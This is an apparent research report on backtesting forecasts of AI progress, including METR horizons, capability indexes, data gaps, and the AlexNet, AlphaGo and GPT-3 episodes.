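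Estimates for the newest models are the most sensitive to such choices because these models are close to the limit of the task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but only seven hours and 11 minutes when the roughly 15% of tasks that are public are excluded. METR traces nearly all of this difference to a handful of research engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. Warning rules depend heavily on the latest point in a series, which is the least certain one here.

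### Why a capability index keeps changing its past

An old model's position on a capability index can change even if nobody retests the model or corrects a mistake. The index is fitted by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so new scores can change both sets of estimates.

This example uses the index formula from the first section, with α = 1 throughout. An easy benchmark has a fixed difficulty of 0. Model P scores 88% on it, which puts P's capability at 2. P also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Q has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts Q's capability one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 3.

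Now a new model, R, scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the harder one. R's results imply that the harder benchmark has a difficulty of 3, while P's imply 2. A least-squares fit to the log-odds of the scores gives 2.5. R's scores alone raise Q's estimated capability from 3 to 3.5 and P's from 2 to 2.25.

Deleting R from the finished index does not undo this, because R's results have changed the values for P and Q. The analyst has to remove the individual scores published after the origin and fit the whole index again. The formula and settings should also be the ones in use at the time. Epoch AI's comparison of progress before and after the first reasoning models would need to be refitted this way to count as a test of warning, because the later models help determine the scale for the earlier ones.

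### Gaps in the public record

A reconstruction can use only what somebody recorded. Costa audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 and checked whether it could support forecasts that link compute to capability. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR task horizon, but only seven had both.

All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters are public, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. All but one of the closed systems had a horizon, but most lacked a compute estimate. These gaps partly reflect developers' decisions about what to disclose, so they can't be treated as random. Only seven systems had both figures. A backtest of compute as a warning of rising task horizons would therefore show little about ordinary progress, let alone jumps.

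The measurements also depend heavily on one organisation. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a single error in either could affect many of them. Finding that METR's figures and another series moved together would be better evidence than agreement among METR's 52 figures.

Costa also tested whether analysts can combine figures from different versions of a measurement. For seven systems with horizons on both METR versions, each doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Multiplying the old figures by a constant would therefore not convert them correctly.

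With only seven systems, such a test has little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. A mismatch in growth rates had to be about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% mismatch would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The test comparing the knowledge benchmark MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, had even less power. It used six systems, and on a log-odds scale it had only a 6% chance of detecting a mismatch as small as the one Costa observed.

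Undetected mismatches of this size matter for a backtest because, if a benchmark's successor makes progress look 10% or 20% faster, a chained series will show a slope change on the date of the switch. Benchmark developers could reduce the problem by testing a few dozen old models on each new version before those models become unavailable. Costa's record also helps because it dates releases, results and corrections separately, so a later analyst can see which figures existed on a given forecast date.

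### Language models as forecasters

Researchers increasingly use language models to make forecasts, which are harder to backtest because a model's training text may include the outcome. Deleting later rows from a spreadsheet keeps that data out of a trend line, but doesn't remove it from the text a language model was trained on.

Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic statistics, asked them to forecast a variable such as the US interest rate, and told them not to use any knowledge from after a stated cutoff date. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff but a false current date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same range of forecasts both times, because the permitted information was identical, but none of the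 tested models did. Failing this test casts serious doubt on a model's backtested accuracy, though passing it would not prove that the model was free of later knowledge.

The safer approach is to test a model only on events after its training data end. The forecasting company FutureSearch does this and also stores copies of web pages in advance, because a forecaster usually needs to do research. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* reports that the company saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question. The company considers search engines' date filters inadequate because publishers update old articles and the search results themselves can reveal later events.

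A backtest that uses a current leading model as the forecaster is restricted to recent events. The model's training text already covers AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and o1, so an accurate forecast of those jumps would be almost worthless as evidence. Researchers have trained models only on text from before a given year, but Eliseev and Seleznev note that these are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern systems. Even if such a model forecast an old jump correctly, the result might reveal little about how well a much more capable forecaster would do.

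## ImageNet error rates before the 2012 result

The ImageNet contest has the shortest record of the four episodes. Each year from 2010, teams received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They trained their programs on these and then used them to classify at least 100,000 new photographs.

A photograph can show several objects but has only one official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. To avoid penalising a program for naming the apple, the organisers let it give five answers. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. The top-1 error counts only the program's first choice, so it is higher.

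| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Second-best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The Toronto team also entered a version trained on extra ImageNet photographs, which reached 15.3%. The 16.4% figure is fairer to compare with earlier winners because that entry was trained only on the data the organisers supplied.

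The first two winners fed hand-designed image features to a standard classifier. AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels. It was a convolutional neural network, a type that applies the same small filters across the whole image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives its size as 60 million parameters.

### A line through two points

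In early 2012 a forecaster had two results to work with. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, to 25.8%, so a straight line gave 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, seven points lower. At the old rate, the fall from 25.8% to 16.4% would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

The same calculation on other scales gives larger jumps:

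| Scale | Forecast for 2012 | Years ahead at 16.4% | Years ahead at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.4% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Logit of the error rate | 23.5% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 23.6% | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 23.8% | 5.7 | 7.1 |

The four forecasts are almost identical, and AlexNet beat all of them by about seven points. But the number of years doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, because the scales further down the table give more weight to each point of improvement as the error gets smaller.

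In its case study *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts reports a jump of three years using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. It considers the last two measures more plausible because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But it calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

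On the raw scale, no result could have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, because even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend line. On the logarithmic scale, a result ten years ahead needed an error rate of about 9.7%, which no winner achieved until 2014. AlexNet's failure to reach the threshold is therefore weak evidence that progress was smooth. AlexNet does pass the two-year threshold proposed earlier, on both the raw and logit scales, but the contest had too few previous results to qualify under that rule.

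### Why the forecast has no usable interval

A forecaster normally estimates uncertainty from how far the data scatter around the fitted line, but two points always lie exactly on a line, so there is no scatter to measure here. The usual formula divides by the number of points minus two, which in this case is zero.

The forecaster can still assume that each year's winning error differs from a smooth trend by a random amount with standard deviation s. The linear forecast is twice the 2011 result minus the 2010 result, so its variance is 4s² + s². Random variation in the 2012 result adds another s², so the standard deviation of the forecast error is √6 × s, or about 2.4s.

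If s is one percentage point, the 95% interval for 2012 runs from 18.6% to 28.2%, and AlexNet is well outside it. If s is two points, the interval widens to 13.8% to 33.0% and includes AlexNet. The threshold is an s of about 1.5 points, and the two winning results aren't enough to determine whether the true value was above or below it.

Measurement error was small: Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% intervals of only about 0.3 points either side of the score for the leading 2014 entries. The larger uncertainty came from which teams entered and what they tried. In each of the first two contests, the winner beat the second-best team by more than five points. Xerox cut its error by 7.8 points in a single year, from 33.6% to 25.8%, not far short of the 9.4-point fall that AlexNet produced.

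Someone who extended Xerox's progress by another year would have forecast an error rate of 18.0% for 2012. That is much closer to AlexNet's result than a forecast from the trend in winning scores, but only by luck, because Xerox's own 2012 entry had an error rate of 27.1%.

The task also changed between contests. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the number of categories and photographs stayed about the same. Even so, some of the 2.4-point improvement could have come from the new categories.

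Without AlexNet, the best error in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before. The dog breeds may have made the test harder, or hand-designed features may have stopped improving. The error rate predicted by the trend line was seven points too high for the neural network and nearly three points too low for the best of the other programs.

### Neural networks in other contests

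A forecaster would have found more evidence outside ImageNet. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three image benchmarks. It used convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do many calculations at once. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that this was 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code, which cut some training runs from months to days.

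Also in January 2011, convolutional networks took the top places in the online round of a German traffic-sign contest, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. In the final later that year, the winning networks misclassified 0.56% of the signs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that this was half the human error rate and a sixth of the error rate of the best method without a neural network.

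Speech recognition was improving too. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on frames from YouTube videos and then adapted it to ImageNet. The paper first appeared in December 2011, and its July 2012 version gives an accuracy of 15.8% across 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. Also in July 2012, about three months before the 2012 contest result, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) at Toronto reported a record top-1 error of 42.4% on the 2010 contest's photographs, against a previous best of 45.7%, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature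 detectors*. They used dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step so that the units don't come to rely on one another.

A crude way to turn these results into forecasts is to assume that a neural network would cut the ImageNet contest's error by the same proportion.

| Earlier result | Previous best error | Neural network's error | Reduction | Same reduction from 25.8% |
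|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in phone calls, 2011 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% | 17% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), February 2012 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% | 16% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters, February 2012 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% | 17% |
| Photographs of toys (NORB), February 2012 | 5.0% | 2.7% | 46% | 14% |
| ImageNet, 22,000 categories, by July 2012 | about 90.7% | 84.2% | 7% | 24% |
| ImageNet, 2010 contest photographs (top-1), July 2012 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 7% | 24% |

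The forecasts in the first four rows are very close to AlexNet's 16.4%. The two ImageNet rows give 24%, which is no better than the straight-line forecast. Le and colleagues reported a 70% improvement in accuracy, but this reduced errors by only 7%, because the earlier system got more than nine in ten photographs wrong.

In the summer of 2012, a careful forecaster would probably have given most weight to the tests on ImageNet, which suggested ordinary progress that year. An analyst who knows the outcome will be tempted to prefer CIFAR-10, and can defend the choice because that dataset consists of photographs of everyday objects.

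The last row probably understated what the network could do in the contest, which used top-5 error. The 2010 winner's top-5 error was about 60% of its top-1 error. Krizhevsky and colleagues report in their abstract that AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.9% and a top-1 error of 39.7% on the same photographs, a ratio of about 48%. At that ratio, the July network's top-5 error would have been around 20%, a clear warning. But the AlexNet figures were published only after the contest.

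### Who made the connection

There were good reasons to doubt that the earlier successes would carry over to ImageNet. The traffic-sign contest had 43 categories, and *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, notes that road signs follow clear design rules meant to make them easy to recognise. The programs also received each sign already cut out of the street scene. CIFAR-10 has ten categories and images only 32 pixels wide.

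The Chinese character results are harder to dismiss. That test had 3,755 categories and about 939,000 training images, so neural networks had already handled a problem of roughly ImageNet's size. It was still unclear whether a method that worked on isolated characters would work on cluttered photographs. The speech results required a bigger leap, because they were relevant only to someone who already believed that deep networks were a general method and that gains on sound were evidence about pictures.

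The competing teams had the strongest incentive to notice the promise of deep learning, but they mostly did not act on it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. It also quotes deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as recalling that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before that contest. Entries are imperfect evidence of what the teams believed, since a team might have found deep learning promising but lacked the software or expertise to train a large network.

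The clearest examples of people who did make the connection are the groups building these systems. Le and colleagues suspected that networks had learned only simple features partly because training was slow, which led researchers to shrink their models and datasets to finish in a practical time. They responded by training on 1,000 machines for three days. Hinton and colleagues cited recent gains in speech recognition in the paper that reported their ImageNet record, and used dropout to improve results in both fields.

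Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote that paper, went on to build AlexNet with Hinton. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton told the museum that "Ilya thought we should do it". This suggests that the team expected the attempt to be worthwhile, but Hinton was speaking after the success, and his remark doesn't show that they predicted an error of 16%.

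### What this episode can test

The ImageNet contest's error rates could not have been used to predict AlexNet, because they were published only once a year and the first one that clearly broke from the earlier trend was AlexNet's own. A backtest can still use them to check whether a warning issued at that point would have been useful.

The winning ImageNet error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, nearly five points a year, or about twice the rate before AlexNet. Most teams had switched to convolutional networks by 2013. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error of 2.25% for 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The 2012 result was therefore a sudden drop in error followed by faster progress, and someone who reacted to it that autumn would have done so before most of the later improvement.

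The results from other contests are more interesting as possible warnings because the earliest came more than a year and a half before AlexNet. A rule could raise an alarm whenever one type of method cuts the record error by at least 30% on two unrelated benchmarks within a year. This rule would have given a correct warning here, but only because it was designed with knowledge of the results in the table above.

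To test such a rule, an analyst would also have to apply it to benchmark records from before 2011 and count how often a method that did very well on small datasets failed on a larger one. Without that count, the ImageNet episode provides one possible hit but no false-alarm rate. The PASCAL VOC contest, a smaller image-recognition competition that began in 2005, would be a reasonable place to start.

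## Go ratings and expert opinion before AlphaGo

Computer Go has a much longer record than the ImageNet contest. Programs had played people in public for decades, so outsiders could estimate their strength from the results. This backtest uses the information that was public at the end of September 2015, just before AlphaGo's private match against Fan Hui.

### Ranks, handicaps and Elo points

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Amateurs advance down the kyu ranks to 1-kyu, then up the dan ranks from 1-dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9-dan. When players differ in strength, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur rank between them.

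A handicap measures a gap in strength directly. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a handicap of n stones as a gap of n − ½ stones, so a program that has an even chance against a top professional when given four stones is about 3.5 stones weaker. The site also puts professionals and amateurs on one scale by treating a 9-dan professional as a 9-dan amateur and each professional rank as a third of a stone. On that scale, this program is 5.5 dan.

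On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. One stone, or rank, is worth more Elo points at higher skill levels, because strong players make better use of a small advantage. *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, by the amateur 3-dan gennan, puts one rank at about 50 points near 10-kyu, 100 near 1-dan and 200 near 7-dan. A program that gains one stone every year therefore gains more Elo points each year.

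### The record up to September 2015

Chess programs search through possible moves and evaluate the positions they lead to. This works badly in Go, because a player can have more than 250 moves to choose from and it is hard to calculate who is ahead. Around 2006, programmers switched to Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random games from a position to the end and counts the wins. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives an example in which one move leads to a win in 73% of random games and another in 54%. The program explores the more promising moves further and builds a tree of likely continuations. Programs improved quickly after the switch and could also use extra processors, which had hardly helped them between 2000 and 2006.

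*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that Go programs were improving by about one stone a year. Zen, one of the strongest programs, had gained close to one dan a year on the online server KGS. But progress had often been uneven. In the Ing Challenges, a series of prize games against young trainee professionals that ended in 2000, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall over another three-year period.

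The match list at computer-go.info includes these wins over professionals:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4-dan | 6 stones | 1.8 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 5 stones | 3.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
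| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |

By this measure, programs made no progress for three years. Cho also played Crazy Stone in March 2015, giving it a three-stone handicap, and won. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had helped develop the Go program Fuego, wrote in July 2014 that progress had slowed over the past few years. Results without a handicap were consistent with this, as Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014.

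However, single games are very noisy evidence. At one event in 2015, Zen played three professionals with a four-stone handicap. It beat a 5-dan, which implies a strength above 4.2 dan, but lost to a 1-dan, which implies a strength below 2.8 dan. The programs also ran on very different hardware from one event to the next.

Nobody revises old match results, so today's list cut off at September 2015 should be close to the data available then. The handicap rule and the Elo conversion are less safe to use in a backtest, because both come from pages written or updated after AlphaGo's result was public.

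### Extrapolating to champion strength

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, or about 6.7 dan on the combined scale. The table starts from 5.5 dan in March 2015 and extends several possible trends.

| Gain per year | Basis | Reaches Fan Hui's level | Reaches top professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 stones | Zen's wins from July 2010 to March 2012 | September 2015 | October 2016 |
| 1 stone | Grace's estimate | May 2016 | September 2018 |
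| 0.5 stones | Half of Grace's estimate, to allow for the slowdown | July 2017 | March 2022 |
| 0 stones | The four-stone wins since March 2012 | never | never |

A reasonable forecast would have put champion strength in September 2018, with a range from late 2016 to 2022 or later. The fastest row is probably too optimistic, because it depends on two games and Zen's KGS rating rose only about half as fast. The starting level could also be off by a stone in either direction, which would move the central date by a year.

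AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, seven months earlier than the central forecast but within its range. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, earlier than any row of the table allows.

A forecast made in March 2012 would have been more accurate. Programs had just reached 5.5 dan, and at one stone a year they would have caught up with the top professionals in September 2015. Hiroshi Yamashita had made a similar extrapolation in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, as Brundage recounts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). His prediction was only one year too early. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have pushed the date back if he had redone the calculation after progress slowed. The ratings therefore gave no warning in the years before the jump, and carefully updating on them would have made the forecast worse.

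### Neural networks and the arrival of Google

The better warning came from research on predicting experts' moves. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, published in December 2014, described networks that set a new record on this task. Clark and Storkey had kept the networks small to save training time and expected larger ones to do better. They wrote that the obvious next step was to let a network suggest moves to a Monte Carlo program, and they thought the combination could well surpass the best existing programs.

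Later that month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported a 12-layer network that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a 6-dan human. Without looking ahead, the network won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional search program, and matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move.

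This was strong evidence that the field was about to improve. If a network with no search could match a program that relied entirely on search, combining them was likely to produce something stronger than either. The result came 10 months before the Fan Hui match and 15 months before the Lee Sedol match.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build AlexNet and now worked at Google Brain. Two other co-authors, Aja Huang and David Silver, were at DeepMind, which Google had bought that year. Grace had noted in 2013 that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, so the trend of one stone a year described what small teams could do. By the end of 2014, it was public knowledge that a much richer organisation was interested in Go.

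Forecasters could not have used the papers to predict when the jump would come or how large it would be. Nobody had a formula for converting move-prediction accuracy into stones. Progress after earlier breakthroughs had also been slow. In August 2009, Fuego beat a 9-dan professional without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board, but programs did not match top professionals on the full board for more than six years. A rule that raised an alarm at every impressive result of this kind would have raised at least one far too early.

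Other teams were starting to use neural networks. Brundage describes a burst of progress in the weeks and months before DeepMind announced its result in January 2016. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan on KGS. Most of this came too late to inform a forecast made in September 2015.

### What the experts expected

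The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, the creator of Crazy Stone and a pioneer of Monte Carlo tree search. In the spring of 2014, just after his program beat Yoda, a *Wired* reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions.

His guess implies a gain of about 0.35 stones a year. That is a third of Grace's long-run rate, but programs had needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals for two years running, so the guess was not unreasonable given the recent record. It became much harder to defend that December, when the move-prediction papers came out.

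Brundage writes that he and others said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified. At a conference in early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling answered five years at most. Brundage also reports that a gathering of game-AI experts around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

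These anecdotes don't show what the typical expert believed. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts on the future of computer Go, and he thinks the claim that they believed AlphaGo's level of play was a decade away rests on cherry-picked opinions. His own examples are open to the same objection, since he collected them after the result was known. The published record is also thin. Schaeffer and colleagues expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date. A backtest of expert opinion therefore has no median forecast to score, only a few individual answers ranging from under five years to ten.

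### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI can advance in sudden leaps, and he sees AlphaGo as an example. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he wrote that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. He accepts that the underlying technology developed gradually. But in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo's technical precursors would not have shown up as smooth progress on a graph of Go-playing strength.

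The match record supports him on that point, since the best results were flat for three years and then rose by at least 3.5 stones in one year. How far ahead of the trend this put AlphaGo depends on the scale and the starting date. The next table applies AI Impacts' formula to the win over Lee Sedol, assuming AlphaGo played at exactly top professional strength. The Elo column assumes that the final gap was worth 200 points per stone. It also assumes that earlier progress was about 133 points a year, which equals one stone a year at around 3-dan.

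| Start of the gap | Years ahead in stones | Years ahead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012, the first four-stone win over a 9-dan | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| March 2015, the most recent one | 2.5 | 4.3 |

AI Impacts' method would normally start from 2012, because the later wins only equalled the record. AlphaGo's 4–1 score suggests it was about a stone stronger than Lee, which would add one to two years to every figure. Even then, none comes close to ten years. On this evidence, AlphaGo was between on schedule and about six years early.

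AlphaGo's rise of 3.5 stones was smaller than the four stones that programs had gained in a single year of the Ing Challenges, but it was worth about 700 Elo points, compared with only about 200 for the earlier gain. The earlier programs had improved from roughly 11-kyu to 7-kyu, where each stone is worth fewer Elo points.

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones in hindsight because they made AlphaGo look predictable, when Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo. The second reply is good, since Grace had published the one-stone trend in 2013. The first is weaker because Christiano took the earlier pace to be about 200 Elo points a year, which is too fast if a stone was worth fewer Elo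 points at the level where programs were then playing.

Christiano concluded that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was close to the trend, and thought the real departure came with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate gaps at the top, Christiano's best guess was that it was about ten years ahead of the trend. A backtest that stopped at the Lee Sedol match would miss this larger jump.

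DeepMind's lead over its competitors did not last long. Late in 2016, Zen won one of three games without a handicap against Cho, who had beaten Crazy Stone the year before while giving it three stones. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of one company far ahead, because DeepMind had published its method in January and other programmers could copy it.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to drawing general conclusions from any of this. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small advances, and he sees no sign that AI is different. He argues that one large advance in AI, like one large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such events occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether machine learning advances in unusually large steps by checking whether its citations are concentrated in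 unusually few papers.

Hanson's claim concerns AI as a whole, so evidence from Go alone can't settle it. But most of a decade's progress in Go followed two changes of method, Monte Carlo search and neural networks, with a slow period in between. Hanson's earthquake comparison also assumes that the earlier estimate already allowed for an event of this size. Anyone who had thought such a leap almost impossible should have revised their view considerably.

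Brundage accepts that AlphaGo was impressive but argues that the old trend described small teams with modest hardware, so a fair comparison has to adjust for computing power, data and effort. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He suggests that AlphaGo might not have departed from the trend at all once these adjustments are made.

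Forecasters could have made part of the hardware adjustment in advance. Grace had reported that doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. At 200 points per stone, eight times the hardware would add at most 1.5 stones and 32 times at most 2.5. Those gains would have moved the central forecast from September 2018 to March 2017 or to March 2016, the month of the Lee Sedol match, but nobody outside DeepMind knew which multiple to use. There was also evidence that hardware alone was not enough. In 2010 a version of the program MoGo running on 512 supercomputer cores still needed seven stones to beat a 5-dan professional, whereas a year later Zen, running on 26 cores, beat a 6-dan with five stones.

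The other two adjustments were harder to make. Maddison and colleagues had shown that a network could learn from the large collections of expert games available, but not how much a complete program would gain. The size of DeepMind's team, 15 to 20 people by Brundage's count, became known only when the result did, and no one had measured how many stones of strength a larger team would add. Brundage acknowledges that he had not worked out what adjusted forecasts would have predicted at different dates. His claim that the trend might have held is plausible, but it remains untested until someone sets the adjustments without using AlphaGo's result.

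## Loss curves and benchmark scores before GPT-3

By the end of April 2020, a month before OpenAI described GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had published a formula linking training compute to a measure of how well a language model performs. The ImageNet and Go records offered forecasters no such formula. This backtest uses the formula and the benchmark scores that were public at the time.

### What loss measures

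A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model was not trained on, and a lower average is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30 nats, and one that gave them all 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

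In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss changed across models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. When a developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The exponent is small, so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by only 11%. But the relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

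### Extrapolating to GPT-3

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, or 3,600 petaflop/s-days. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.77 nats, compared with 2.22 for a model trained with a hundredth as much. With the hundredfold increase, the probability the model typically gives the correct token rises from about 11% to 17%. Outsiders did not know GPT-3's training compute in April 2020, so this calculation tests the formula but not a complete forecast.

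Kaplan and colleagues had found good reason to doubt the extrapolation. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, their formulas contradicted each other, because the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing training data should allow. They put the uncertainty in this threshold at a factor of ten in either direction, so GPT-3 was already in the range where the power law might fail.

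The trend held when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended it by two orders of magnitude and reported "only a slight (if any) departure". The figure of 1.77 is not directly comparable with GPT-3's loss, because GPT-3 was tested on different text and the constant in the formula depends on the vocabulary. The result therefore confirms only the shape of the curve.

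Measured by loss, GPT-3 was not a jump, so an alarm for departures from the trend would not have gone off. The formula may also have helped bring about GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute for larger models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3.

### What benchmark scores suggested

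Someone watching benchmarks would have expected modest gains from GPT-3. The record on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, was 68.0%, set by a model with 17 billion parameters. The latest doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points. Bisk and colleagues, quoted by Brown and colleagues, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 3.4 doublings more, so a gain of 1.5 points per doubling would have raised the score to about 73%.

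GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples in its prompt, close to this forecast. It scored 86% with few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples in the prompt. The examples showed that the answer had to be a single word. Even a 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 78% this way, beating a model six times its size. Much of the gain on LAMBADA therefore came from the prompting method, which neither the compute record nor the benchmark record would have captured.

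Few-shot prompting had looked unpromising. Brown and colleagues suspected that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt would improve with scale, as loss did, and they built GPT-3 partly to test this. According to their paper, earlier work on few-shot prompting had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 scored 30%.

### Which abilities grew smoothly

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text. This allows a second backtest, from the position of someone at OpenAI who had tested the seven smaller models but not the largest. The first forecast in the table comes from fitting a line to those seven models' few-shot scores against the logarithm of model size and extending it to 175 billion parameters. The second is made the same way, but with the logit of each score.

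| Test | 13-billion model | Forecast from scores | Forecast from logits | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, average of eight language tasks | 67% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| SAT analogies | 54% | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 58% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 28% | 38% | 54% | 38% |
| Removing symbols inserted into words | 27% | 32% | 91% | 67% |
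| Three-digit addition | 8% | 8% | 16% | 80% |

The forecasts for the SuperGLUE average are within three points of the actual score, but those for single tasks range from almost exact to more than 70 points too low. Smooth progress can also be hard to forecast. Brown and colleagues describe TriviaQA scores as growing smoothly with model size, but both forecasts are at least 16 points too high because the gains were slowing.

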